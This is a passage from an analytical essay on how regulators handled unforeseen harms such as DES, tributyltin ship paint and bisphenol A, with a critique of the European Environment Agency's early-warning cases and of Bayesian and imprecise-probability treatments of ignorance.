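Before 1970 nobody seems to have imagined that a drug taken during pregnancy could give the daughter cancer twenty years later. Thalidomide had shown a decade earlier that drugs could injure a foetus, but those injuries were visible at birth. The broader hazard, that DES might harm the foetus, was easier to foresee. Scientists had reported from 1938 that DES caused cancer in laboratory animals, and they knew that chemicals could cross the placenta. In 1948 Bernard Laplan, a physician who believed in the treatment, warned of possible "latent effects" on the infant's reproductive and hormonal system, but these had not been tested for. When biologists later gave DES to pregnant mice, they found abnormalities in the offspring much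 like those in people, so a long-term mouse study in the 1940s would probably have given a warning.

### Ship paint and sea snails

Shipowners put poison in hull paint to keep off barnacles and seaweed. Tributyltin (TBT), which paint makers adopted in the 1960s, worked better than copper and took much of the market in the 1970s. Early tests on other sea life looked mainly at deaths, and experts concluded that TBT was harmful only at concentrations of micrograms per litre.

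In 1970 a biologist reported that female dogwhelks, a common shore snail, were growing penises in Plymouth Sound, far more often near the harbour than away from it. Scientists did not identify TBT as the cause until the early 1980s. TBT interferes with the snails' steroid hormones, and the change, called imposex, can begin at a few nanograms per litre, roughly a thousandth of the level that had worried the experts. Females start to become sterile at 3 to 5 nanograms per litre, and at 10 almost all are affected. Cleaning the hull of one large ship released an estimated 100 grams of TBT, enough to bring 20 billion litres of seawater, or 8,000 Olympic swimming pools, to 5 nanograms per litre if it mixed evenly.

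In Arcachon Bay on the French Atlantic coast, imposex nearly wiped out the oyster drill, a snail that eats oysters, so oyster farmers had little reason to regret its decline. Then the oysters failed too. They spawned normally in the summer of 1976, but few larvae survived, and adults grew shells so deformed that some were ball-shaped and nobody would buy them. Annual production fell from at least 10,000 tonnes to 3,000 by 1981. France banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres in 1982, and the oyster beds recovered within a few years.

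Britain was slower. In 1985 it set a target of 20 nanograms of TBT per litre, which it thought would protect marine life, but dogwhelks become sterile at a quarter of that level or less. Many coastal waters exceeded the target. In 1987 the government banned the sale of TBT paint for small boats, and in 1989 it cut the target to 2 nanograms. Governments later agreed to remove TBT from the hulls of all ships by 2008. *Endocrine active industrial chemicals* (2003) describes TBT as the hormone-disrupting chemical with the clearest link to damage in aquatic life.

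No one had imagined that a barnacle poison would masculinise snails. The effect of long exposure to very low doses had not been tested, though at first chemists could not have reliably measured such low concentrations in the sea. The snails were more sensitive than the instruments, which is one reason to include wildlife in monitoring programmes.

### The tubes that leaked

Just after Christmas 1987, Soto and her colleague Carlos Sonnenschein were growing human breast cancer cells that multiply only in the presence of oestrogen. They had filtered the oestrogen out of the blood serum in some of their dishes, so the cells there should have stopped multiplying, but every dish was crowded with cells. A second batch gave the same result, while cells that don't respond to oestrogen behaved normally, so something in the laboratory had to be acting as an oestrogen.

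*Hormonal Sabotage* (Colborn, Dumanoski and Myers, 1996) describes how Soto and Sonnenschein spent four months ruling out possible sources before they traced the contamination to the plastic centrifuge tubes in which they stored the serum. The manufacturer, Corning, had changed the resin to make the tubes less brittle but had kept the same catalogue number, and it refused to disclose the new recipe, calling it a trade secret. At the end of 1989 Soto and Sonnenschein identified the chemical themselves as nonylphenol, which manufacturers add to some plastics to make them more stable. When they injected it into female rats without ovaries, the lining of the womb grew, as it would with natural oestrogen. *p-Nonyl-phenol* (Soto, Justicia and colleagues, 1991) warned that plastics containing the chemical could spoil experiments and medical tests, and might harm people.

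Nobody in the laboratory had imagined that a plastic tube could release a chemical that acts like a hormone. If anyone had, testing the idea would have been simple, because Soto's cells responded within four days. Testing for harm to people is harder, because a chemical that makes cells multiply in a dish may have no noticeable effect in a body that breaks it down quickly.

Endocrinologists at Stanford University reported a similar discovery in 1993. An oestrogen-like substance in their yeast experiments turned out to be bisphenol A (BPA), which leached from polycarbonate flasks when they sterilised water. This surprise was more avoidable. According to Gross, scientists had first reported BPA's oestrogenic activity in 1936, and the manufacturer, GE Plastics, apparently knew that heat and harsh cleaners released it. But GE's chemical test could not detect BPA below 10 parts per billion, while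 2 to 5 parts were enough to affect cells. By then, people could have imagined that BPA would leak from the plastic and act as an oestrogen, but they had not tested for such small amounts.

### When less does more

Some endocrinologists think hormone disruptors can also violate the assumption that smaller doses do less harm. A hormone may stimulate its receptors at low concentrations but saturate them and shut down the response at high concentrations. The dose-response curve is then *non-monotonic*, meaning that it changes direction as the dose increases.

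As an invented example, suppose that a chemical's effect on the developing prostate, as a percentage of the largest possible effect, is

E = 100 × d/(d + 1) × 100/(d + 100)

where d is the daily dose in micrograms per kilogram. The first fraction grows as the chemical occupies more receptors. The second shrinks as high doses switch the response off.

| Dose (µg/kg a day) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
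|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (%) | 9 | 50 | 83 | 50 | 9 | 1 |

A toxicologist who tests only 10,000 micrograms and above will see almost no effect on the prostate. If no other harm appears at 10,000, the toxicologist may call that dose harmless, divide it by 1,000 for safety and set the limit at 10 micrograms, where the effect is greatest. A large enough safety factor would help, but only tests at low doses could show how large.

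The theory of non-monotonic dose-response curves matters less to this history than its prominence suggests. Doctors gave DES at high doses, and TBT does more damage to snails as its concentration rises. Tests of the right animals for the right effects would have detected the harm from both chemicals, whatever the shape of the curve. The argument over non-monotonic curves is mostly about chemicals such as BPA.

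Vom Saal's group reported in 1997 that giving pregnant mice trace amounts of BPA enlarged the prostates of their male offspring. Industry laboratories repeated the work and found no such effect, but Channda Gupta, an independent pharmacologist, did find one. A US government panel concluded in 2001 that there was "credible evidence" of low-dose effects, but that nobody had established them as general or reproducible.

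By the end of 2004, vom Saal and the endocrinologist Claude Hughes had counted 115 published studies of low doses. Ninety per cent of the government-funded studies reported significant effects, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal and Hughes pointed out that many industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Hughes added that academics might be biased too, because positive results help them renew their grants.

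Lorenz Rhomberg, a consultant who had worked for the industry, objected that such counts include any study that found an effect on anything at any dose, even if it found nothing at neighbouring doses. The objection is serious, because a study that measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one. But false alarms should have turned up in industry's studies too, so they can't explain why those studies found nothing. Insensitive animals and selective reporting are likelier explanations, though counting studies can't show how much each contributed. Gross, whose article is the source for this exchange, openly sympathises with the endocrinologists.

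### A thousandfold disagreement

European regulators have since moved a long way towards vom Saal's view of BPA, but not together. A *tolerable daily intake* is the amount assessors think a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The limits below are in nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight.

| Assessor and year | Tolerable daily intake (ng/kg) | Effect behind the limit |
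|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 (temporary) | Changes in kidney weight in mice |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 | More of a type of immune cell in mice |
| Germany's BfR, 2023 | 200 | Lower sperm count in rats |
| UK Committee on Toxicity, 2026 | 200 | Adopts the BfR limit |

The limit was 50,000 nanograms before 2015. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) cut it to 0.2 nanograms, one 20,000th of the 2015 figure. EFSA's panel relied on an experiment in which mice exposed in the womb and through their mothers' milk had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, which promote inflammation. The panel calculated that the corresponding human dose was 8.2 nanograms. It divided this by 50 to allow for differences between mice and people (a factor of 2.5), differences among people (10) and remaining doubts (2), then rounded the result up to 0.2.

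The European Medicines Agency (EMA) rejected the new limit. In a joint report, EFSA and EMA (2023) agree that the mice had more Th17 cells but disagree on whether this counts as harm. EFSA accepts a change in cells as an adverse effect if the evidence as a whole links it to disease, and Th17 cells play a part in psoriasis and asthma. The EMA wants direct evidence that the change leads to disease. The agencies are uncertain about the biology, and they also face ambiguity because they define an adverse effect differently. More mouse data might settle whether Th17 cells cause asthma, but it would not settle how much proof a regulator should demand before acting.

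The EMA and EFSA also disagree about which studies to trust. For new medicines, the EMA relies mainly on experiments that follow official test guidelines, while EFSA also gave weight to academic studies. One of these found fewer egg follicles in exposed mice, an effect that EFSA notes guideline studies would not test for. A regulator that accepts only standard tests risks repeating the failure that let DES and TBT through, but accepting every new measurement will sometimes lead it to mistake a harmless change or a chance result for a hazard.

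The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) thought the immune studies were poorly designed and based its limit on sperm counts. The Committee on Toxicity's *Supplementary statement to the COT's position paper on bisphenol A (BPA)* (2026) sides with the BfR. It reports that the two bodies' conversions from animal to human doses differed by a factor of about a hundred because they used different animal data. Much of the thousandfold gap therefore comes from the conversions rather than the choice between immune cells and sperm. The statement also reports that the FDA reviewed four studies in 2024 and saw no reason to change its position that BPA causes harm only well above the levels people consume.

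Whether ordinary diets are a concern depends on the limit chosen. EFSA's exposure estimates, from data collected between 2008 and 2012, are roughly 100 to 1,000 times its new limit, or about 20 to 200 nanograms. The BfR's limit would allow that much, although the estimates are too rough to rule out that the heaviest consumers exceed it. The BfR and the British committee reject EFSA's new limit, but they agree that its 2015 limit was too high, and both chose one 20 times stricter.

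The European Union restricted BPA without waiting for the agencies to agree. It banned BPA from baby bottles in 2011 and from till receipts in 2020, according to EFSA's *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols*. In December 2024 the European Commission banned it from materials that touch food, including can linings and reusable bottles. The main transition period ended on 20 July 2026, but some uses are allowed until 2028 or 2029, according to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *EU ban on bisphenol A in food contact materials* (2026).

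The ban also covers other hazardous bisphenols, because they resemble BPA in structure and activity. This should keep manufacturers from switching to a similar chemical that is just as harmful. The ban doesn't cover unrelated substitutes, and Dutch government scientists warned in 2016 that most of the alternatives to BPA lacked proper toxicity data. It also doesn't cover everything that gets into food by accident. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Food contact materials in the EU* (2026) reports that in 2022 the Commission found gaps in the control of substances that end up in packaging unintentionally, such as impurities.

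## Did the worst harms come from ignorance?

Nobody had imagined that ship paint could make female snails grow penises, but British officials knew that people might catch BSE and still let sick cattle into the food supply. Ignorance explains the first harm much better than the second. How common each kind of harm is matters to governments, which must divide money and attention between looking for unknown hazards and acting sooner on the ones they have already heard about.

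The strong form of the claim is that the worst technological surprises came from outcomes nobody had listed, not from probabilities that assessors had set too low. This is partly true by definition, because an outcome missing from everyone's list will surprise everyone. To test the claim, we have to ask about harms instead of surprises, and whether most of the illness and damage these technologies caused came from effects nobody had thought of at the time of exposure.

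The European Environment Agency made a weaker claim in 2001. It considered it virtually certain that any risk assessment would leave something out, and it named ozone holes and rare cancers among the unpleasant surprises that can result. On this view ignorance is always present and sometimes disastrous, but the Agency did not estimate how much of the harm ignorance caused. In the preface to its report, the Agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, suggested that a lack of political will had mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. His remark points to a possibility that the strong claim leaves out, which is that assessors may list a harm and judge its likelihood fairly, yet a government or company may still do nothing because action costs too much.

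### What people knew, and when

The Agency dated the state of knowledge for only three of its fourteen cases: asbestos, antibiotics and CFCs. The table below applies the Agency's definitions to the main harm in all fourteen. "Effective action" means an early measure likely to have cut exposure substantially, and "risk" in that column includes harm that was already evident. Several entries are matters of judgement.

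| Case | First use | First early warning | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | Medieval or earlier: unclear | 1376–77, petition against fine nets: uncertainty | 1992, Canadian cod moratorium: risk |
| Radiation | 1895, X-rays: ignorance | 1896, skin and eye injuries: uncertainty | 1961, British regulations: uncertainty |
| Benzene | 1910–14, rubber solvent: uncertainty | 1897, bone marrow disease: uncertainty | 1987, stricter US limit: risk |
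| Asbestos | 1850s: ignorance | 1898, factory inspector's report: uncertainty | 1998–99, British and EU bans: risk |
| PCBs | 1929: ignorance | 1937, animal tests: uncertainty | 1970s, restrictions: uncertainty |
| CFCs | 1930: ignorance | 1974, Molina and Rowland: uncertainty | 1987, Montreal Protocol: uncertainty |
| DES in pregnancy | 1940s: ignorance | 1970, cancers in daughters: uncertainty | 1971, US advice against use: uncertainty |
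| Antibiotics in feed | About 1950: uncertainty | 1969, Swann Committee: uncertainty | 2006, EU ban as growth promoters: uncertainty |
| Sulphur dioxide (lakes) | Centuries of coal burning: ignorance | 1968, Swedish research: uncertainty | 1985, international protocol: risk |
| MTBE | 1979: uncertainty | Before use, persistence and smell on record: uncertainty | 1999, California orders phase-out: risk |
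| Great Lakes pollution | 1940s, DDT: ignorance | 1960s, failing bird colonies: cause unknown | 1972, US ban on DDT: uncertainty |
| TBT | 1960s: ignorance | 1970, deformed snails: cause unknown | 1982, French ban on small boats: uncertainty |
| Hormones in beef | 1950s: uncertainty | 1938, DES causes cancer in animals: uncertainty | 1987, European ban: uncertainty |
| BSE | Early 1900s, cattle remains in feed: ignorance | 1986, first cattle cases: uncertainty | 1989–96, offal and feed controls: uncertainty |

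Nine of the fourteen cases began in ignorance. PCBs are a borderline case, because the European Environment Agency also traces a skin disease linked to them back to 1899, long before mass production. Scientists had grounds for concern about benzene, antibiotics, MTBE and hormones in beef before large-scale use began.

In eleven of the fourteen cases, more than ten years passed between the first warning and effective action. In a growing industry, each year after a warning adds more exposure than any year before it. Suppose that exposure to a chemical doubles every decade, the first warning comes after forty years, and regulators act after sixty. If exposure in the first decade is 1 unit, exposure over the six decades is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, or 63 in all. Ignorance lasts for two-thirds of the time, but 48 of the 63 units, about three-quarters, come after the warning.

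Real industries have grown this fast. Yearly releases of CFCs, for instance, were many times higher in 1970 than in the late 1940s. One forecast expected between 250,000 and 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe after 1999, and all of them come from dust that people breathed after the warning of 1898. The Agency also estimates that the ten-year delay before the United States adopted a stricter benzene limit in 1987 caused more than 200 deaths.

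### Three kinds of failure in one history

The history of radiation includes ignorance, underestimated probabilities and ignored warnings. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and reports of injuries followed within a year. Barrie Lambert, the radiation biologist who wrote the Agency's chapter, found that exposure limits in the 1920s were meant to prevent immediate injuries, and that the people who set them seemed not to realise that cancer would follow years later. A limit proposed in 1925 allowed about 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the limit for workers when Lambert wrote.

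By 1949 experts accepted that any dose of radiation might carry some risk, so the later mistakes were about the size of that risk. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection put the risk of cancer four to five times higher than it had in 1977. Cancer was already a known outcome, but its probability had been set too low. The collapse of Newfoundland's cod in 1992 was a similar failure, because scientists had underestimated how many fish the fleets were killing.

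Doctors also ignored warnings. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, cautioned in the early 1900s against X-raying pregnant women. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked the practice to childhood leukaemia, but her finding was not widely accepted until the 1970s. Richard Doll, another epidemiologist, later estimated that these X-rays had caused about 5% of childhood cancers, or roughly 75 cases a year in Britain. At that rate, a ten-year delay in accepting the finding would have led to about 750 more children developing cancer.

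### A warning about the wrong harm

A defender of the strong claim could reply that early warnings often concerned a lesser harm than the one that eventually mattered most. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the closing chapter of its 2013 volume, calls this pattern "harm expansion". Researchers knew that asbestos scarred the lungs decades before they linked it to mesothelioma, and they knew that PCBs harmed eagles before they linked PCBs to neurological problems in children. They also tended to find harm at lower and lower doses.

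This is a good reply, but the strong claim still fails. The same dust causes both lung scarring and mesothelioma, so a factory owner who cut the dust to prevent scarring would also have prevented some mesothelioma, even without having heard of it. How much would depend on how strict the controls were. The radiation limit of 1925, for example, was low enough to prevent burns but not cancer.

A remedy for a known harm can also do little about an unknown one, or make it worse. After the deadly smogs of the 1950s, taller chimneys and smokeless fuel improved the air in cities. But tall chimneys didn't reduce total sulphur emissions, and winds carried the sulphur to distant lakes and forests. Norway accepted the evidence of damage in 1976, but Britain did not acknowledge the causal link until 1985.

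The answer also depends on what counts as a warning. Nearly all the American exposure to DES took place in ignorance if the first warning came in 1970, when doctors found cancers in the daughters of women who had taken it, but none of it did if the warning came in 1938, when scientists reported that DES caused cancer in animals. The later date is fairer for the daughters' cancer, since nobody had suggested that effect before. But the earlier evidence was reason enough not to give the drug to healthy pregnant women, especially after a 1953 trial found no benefit.

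Another reason TBT and the Great Lakes fit the scheme badly is that people saw the damage first and then had to look for the chemical responsible. In the Great Lakes, more research initially raised more questions about why bird colonies were failing, which made it harder to justify action against any one pollutant.

### "All false negatives"

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, describes all the cases in the first volume as false negatives "where early warnings existed but no preventive action was taken". This is hard to reconcile with the Agency's emphasis on ignorance, because someone who has been warned of a harm is no longer ignorant of it. In 2001 the Agency had used a looser definition, calling the cases false negatives because governments and others had regarded the products as harmless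 until evidence of harm emerged. That definition covers regulators who had no warning as well as those who dismissed one.

The two positions are compatible if people were ignorant before the warning and failed to act after it. Even then, "no preventive action" is too strong. Several governments restricted CFC sprays before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. Europe banned hormones in beef while scientists were still disputing the danger to consumers, so it's hard to call that case a false negative.

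In 2013, the European Environment Agency concluded from most of its cases that acting on early warnings would have saved many lives. This is an argument about acting under uncertainty, since someone had already identified the harm. The cases therefore support the Agency's twelfth lesson, to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, better than its first, to respond to ignorance.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

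Whether it is wise to act on early warnings depends partly on how many prove false. Hansen and Tickner compiled a list of 88 cases in which critics accused governments of overreacting. They searched books, journals and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups.

They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real. To judge the science, they relied first on international panels, then on national bodies, and, where neither had reported, on their own reading of the journals. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

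| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics overlooked other dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would carry risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false positives were American warning labels on saccharin, reluctance to permit food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did less damage than officials feared.

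The swine flu case was the most harmful. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the programme went ahead and reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after reports unexpectedly linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, which would be 200 to 400 people.

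Four out of 88 is reassuring, but the figure depends heavily on the definitions. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the total would rise from 4 (5%) to 36 (41%). Many of these cases may stay unsettled, because safety is very hard to establish. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

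The definition also excludes false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. After the MMR scare, for example, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. It is also odd to exclude nuclear power from the false positives partly because its electricity was expensive, since high cost is not a danger to health.

Some of the classifications are open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner put BSE and its human form among the unsettled cases, although the Agency's first volume had treated BSE as an established hazard. They concede that their judgements are partly subjective, and they published their criteria so that others could repeat the classification.

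A more basic problem is that most of the 88 came from a handful of works by people who thought governments regulate too much. The review is good evidence that those critics chose many of their examples badly. It doesn't show what proportion of all warnings are false, because the 88 weren't drawn from a list of all warnings. The European Environment Agency went too far when it took the figure of four to suggest that the danger of false alarms is considerably smaller than critics claim.

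The Agency's better argument doesn't depend on the count. A government can lift a mistaken ban and lose only some years of benefit, but it can't bring back an extinct species. This is often true of bans but less true of precautions that act on people's bodies, as the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome show.

### The technologies that caused no trouble

The Agency's histories have the same weakness as the list of false alarms. Their editors selected on the outcome by choosing only hazards that were already well known.

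A collection of disasters doesn't show how many warnings were false or how many technologies never attracted a warning. If 20 of 30 disasters followed a warning, scientists might have issued 40 warnings in all, half of which came true, and governments would do well to act on nearly every one. But they might instead have issued 2,000, of which only 1% came true, and acting on each would mean 99 mistakes for every success. Similarly, the ten disasters that came without warning would make ignorance a constant danger if only 100 technologies had never attracted a warning, but a rare one if 10,000 had.

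The Agency's method also made warnings easy to find. It asked every author to date the first warning, which assumes there was one, and an author who knows what went wrong can search a century of publications for someone who worried about it. Rollins looks prophetic because he was right about X-rays, but other experts of his day blamed the injuries on static electricity or on unusually sensitive patients. The Agency asked authors to base their conclusions on "the spirit of the times" rather than on hindsight, which is difficult when they know how each case turned out.

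Selection can also hide ignorance, because histories cover only the harms that doctors have traced to a cause. Doctors could easily have missed that DES caused cancers.

Ecology offers some evidence from outside the Agency's cases. Daniel Doak and colleagues, in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics* (2008), surveyed established field ecologists about large changes in species' numbers caused by processes nobody had suspected. Most had met at least one. This supports the view that ignorance is common in complex natural systems, but it doesn't show how often studies produce such surprises. If each ecologist ran 50 studies and only 2% of studies produced one, 64% of ecologists would still have met at least one. Many of these surprises also did no harm.

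Researchers could test the strong claim better by starting with approvals instead of disasters. They could take every pesticide, medicine and food additive that one country approved in the 1970s. The approval files would show which harms the assessors had considered before anyone knew the outcome. One team, not told which products later caused harm, would collect the warnings published about each product and grade their credibility. Another would record any harm each product later caused and when the exposure responsible for it occurred.

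They could then add up the harm nobody had listed, the harm whose probability assessors had underestimated, and the harm people had judged correctly but done nothing about. The products that caused no trouble would provide the missing comparison. If one product in a hundred causes a serious surprise, a sample of 1,000 should contain about ten, enough for a rough estimate of how common surprises are. They would learn much less from it about the worst harms, because a single case like CFCs can outweigh hundreds of smaller ones, and most samples of that size would not contain one.

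## Can probability theory handle ignorance?

Without such a sample, an official judging a new chemical has no record for estimating the odds of a surprise. On the Bayesian view, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief, the official has odds anyway and reveals them by deciding. If so, the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters much less than Stirling thinks, and ignorance might be just a probability held with very little confidence.

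### Can anyone decide without probabilities?

In the earlier example of the insecticide that might pollute a well field, an official may say that nobody knows the yearly chance of pollution, but still has to approve or refuse the insecticide. If the official weighs only expected costs and benefits, approving it amounts to treating the chance as below the break-even figure of 1 in 50, and refusing it amounts to treating it as above. Waiting for more data doesn't avoid the choice, because the insecticide stays off the market in the meantime.

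The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used choices between bets to measure belief. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if the wells become polluted within a year. If an official considers €30 a fair price for the ticket, whether she is buying or selling, her degree of belief in pollution is 30%.

Her prices also have to be consistent. Suppose she thinks €80 is a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 if the wells stay clean. A trader can then sell her both tickets for €110. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she loses €10 whatever happens. If she had priced the second ticket at €60, the trader would have bought both from her for €90 and collected €100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. She avoids one only if the two prices add up to €100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite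 add up to one.

A trader can use similar bets to exploit other inconsistencies in her prices. Suppose she prices a ticket on pollution that first appears in spring at €10, one on pollution that first appears in autumn at €20, and one that pays in either case at €40. The trader sells her the €40 ticket and buys the other two from her. Any later payments cancel out, so she loses €10 whatever happens. Prices that obey all the laws of probability never allow a Dutch book.

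Regulators don't trade tickets, but the American statistician Leonard Savage reached much the same conclusion in 1954 with an argument that doesn't involve any. He proved that if a person's choices between actions with uncertain results are consistent in certain ways, she acts exactly as if she had given each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a value, and then picked the action with the highest expected value. She need not calculate anything or know what probability is. One of Savage's conditions is the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two actions lead to the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. Bayesians conclude that nobody can make consistent decisions from a state of "no probabilities".

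### Are poor probabilities better than none?

The philosopher Dominic Roser applied this reasoning to precaution in 2017. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* (Roeser 2017), he argues that policymakers almost always have probabilities of some kind, and that they should use even weak ones if, as is often the case, they have nothing better. *Risk and uncertainty*, an online essay that takes the same side, quotes his comparison of ignoring weak probabilities to a visually impaired pilot closing her eyes because she can't see well.

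Roser is most persuasive when he examines rules for deciding without probabilities. The best known, *maximin*, picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Human extinction is a possible outcome of every climate policy, so maximin, taken literally, can't choose between them. Its defenders therefore consider only "realistic" outcomes. But Roser points out that calling an outcome realistic means saying it isn't too improbable, so the rule still relies on probabilities.

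He also rejects the *principle of indifference*, which gives every outcome the same probability, because the result depends on how people list the outcomes. If the outcomes for a new chemical are "harmful" and "harmless", the probability of harm is a half. If they are "harms the liver", "harms the lungs" and "harmless", it is two-thirds. This is a problem for Roser too, since an official with almost no evidence still needs some way to choose a starting probability.

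*Risk and uncertainty* adds that evidence is never completely absent. For example, anyone could say whether a new virus is more likely to kill fewer than a million people or more than a trillion. That comparison is too easy, because the world doesn't have a trillion people. A health ministry faces the harder question of whether to prepare for 10,000 deaths or 10 million. The essay's broader claim that knowledge of probabilities comes in degrees is right, but Stirling's scheme already allows for it.

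The comparison with the pilot also assumes that she knows how bad her eyesight is. The nuclear regulators who relied on models of reactor accidents did not know how wrong the figures were. A weak probability is worth having if its users remember that it is weak. The essay limits its conclusion to "an ideal agent" for this kind of reason. Roser also thinks, according to Roeser, that we should follow precautionary intuitions even when we have probabilities.

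### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that many sensible people make and that no probabilities can explain. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. People first choose between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
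|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100 | €0 | €0 |
| B | €0 | €100 | €0 |
| C | €100 | €0 | €100 |
| D | €0 | €100 | €100 |

Most people prefer A to B, because they know that A has 30 winning balls. Most also prefer D to C, because they know that D has 60. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Preferring A to B means that *r* > *b*. Preferring D to C means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*, which contradicts *r* > *b*.

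The choices break the sure-thing principle, because C and D are A and B with the same €100 added for yellow. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself made these choices when Ellsberg last tested him.

Bayesians reply that the choices are mistakes and can cost money. Suppose a woman holds tickets for B and C, and would pay €5 to swap B for A and €5 to swap C for D. B and C together pay €100 whatever the colour, and so do A and D. After both swaps she still has a guaranteed €100 but has paid €10. She can avoid this loss by considering all her tickets at once and refusing to swap B for A, because B and C already guarantee her €100.

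Another problem is harder to avoid. Suppose she has chosen D over C, and someone offers to tell her for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, C and D both pay. If it isn't, C pays only on red and D only on black, so she would prefer C, just as she preferred A to B. So she knows the news can only make her want to switch to C, which she now considers the worse bet. She might even pay not to hear it. This is awkward for anyone who recommends the same caution to regulators, whose job includes gathering information.

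### Ranges instead of single numbers

Defenders of Ellsberg's choosers replace the single probability with a set of probabilities, an approach called *imprecise probability*. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, and the chooser considers the whole range. One cautious rule judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, which is about €33 for A, nothing for B, €33 for C and €67 for D. A person who follows this rule picks A over B and D over C without contradicting herself.

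Probability ranges also answer the Dutch book argument. De Finetti assumed that a person has one fair price at which she would either buy or sell. Keynes had already objected in 1921 that an insurer who names a premium shows only that he thinks it exceeds the risk. *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) illustrates the point with a ticket for a €100 prize. If someone would buy it for €30 and sell it for €50, we learn only that she puts the chance of winning between 30% and 50%.

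Suppose the official will pay at most €30 for the ticket on polluted wells and sell it for no less than €50. For the ticket on clean wells, her limits are €50 and €70. A trader can't sell her both for more than €80 or buy both for less than €120, so there is no Dutch book. The argument shows that her beliefs must be consistent, but not that each must be a single number. People may not have such numbers anyway. Ha-Duong notes that experts often feel uncomfortable when researchers ask them to divide 100 chips among the possible outcomes, and that when they rate each outcome separately, the ratings don't always add up to 100%.

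A range of probabilities can still support a firm conclusion. Ha-Duong cites a 2005 assessment by Elmar Kriegler, who used imprecise probabilities and found that warming this century was very unlikely to stay below 2°C without new policies.

The rule of comparing options by their lowest expected payoff is less convincing. Roser imagines one urn in which 1% of the tickets win and another in which the proportion is unknown. The unknown urn might contain no winning tickets, so the rule favours the 1% urn, but few people would choose that one. A range also does not always settle a decision. The range for the polluted wells extends above and below the break-even figure, so the official still has to choose.

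### A colour that nobody listed

Bettors on Ellsberg's urn know that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Ha-Duong treats an urn with an incomplete list of colours as a separate problem. Every probability function in a set covers the same list of outcomes, O, so widening the range of probabilities for black does not give any probability to blue, which isn't on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision theorists use "decision under ignorance" for cases with no information about probabilities, whereas Stirling uses "ignorance" for cases where the list of outcomes is itself incomplete.

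Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, simplify a decision Australians faced in the 1920s. A conservationist is thinking of releasing a moth to destroy prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She lists two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. If she gives the first a probability of 0.9, she must give the second 0.1 to be consistent. That leaves no probability for a possibility she has overlooked, that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests turned out much worse.

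The conservationist's probabilities obey all the laws of probability, so a test of consistency can't reveal the gap. Savage knew about this difficulty. His theory requires a list of every relevant state of the world and the result of each action in each state. He thought it ridiculous to try to plan a whole life this way, and doubted that anyone could plan even a picnic so thoroughly. He therefore restricted the theory to "small worlds", problems simple enough that a person can list everything that matters.

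His own example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two possible states of the egg and three actions give six results to compare, such as a six-egg omelette, five wasted eggs, or an extra saucer to wash.

Savage admitted that he had no general rule for deciding when a world is small enough, and left the decision to judgement and experience. This is a serious gap for a regulator, who may overlook part of a problem and so mistake it for a small world. In 1950, a refrigerator gas would have looked like a small world because chemists could test whether it was poisonous or flammable.

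The restriction also limits the Bayesian objection. Savage proved that a consistent person acts as if she had probabilities for the states on her list. Someone who approved CFCs in 1950 acted as if ozone depletion had a probability of zero, but she didn't believe that, because the idea had never occurred to her.

### "Something else"

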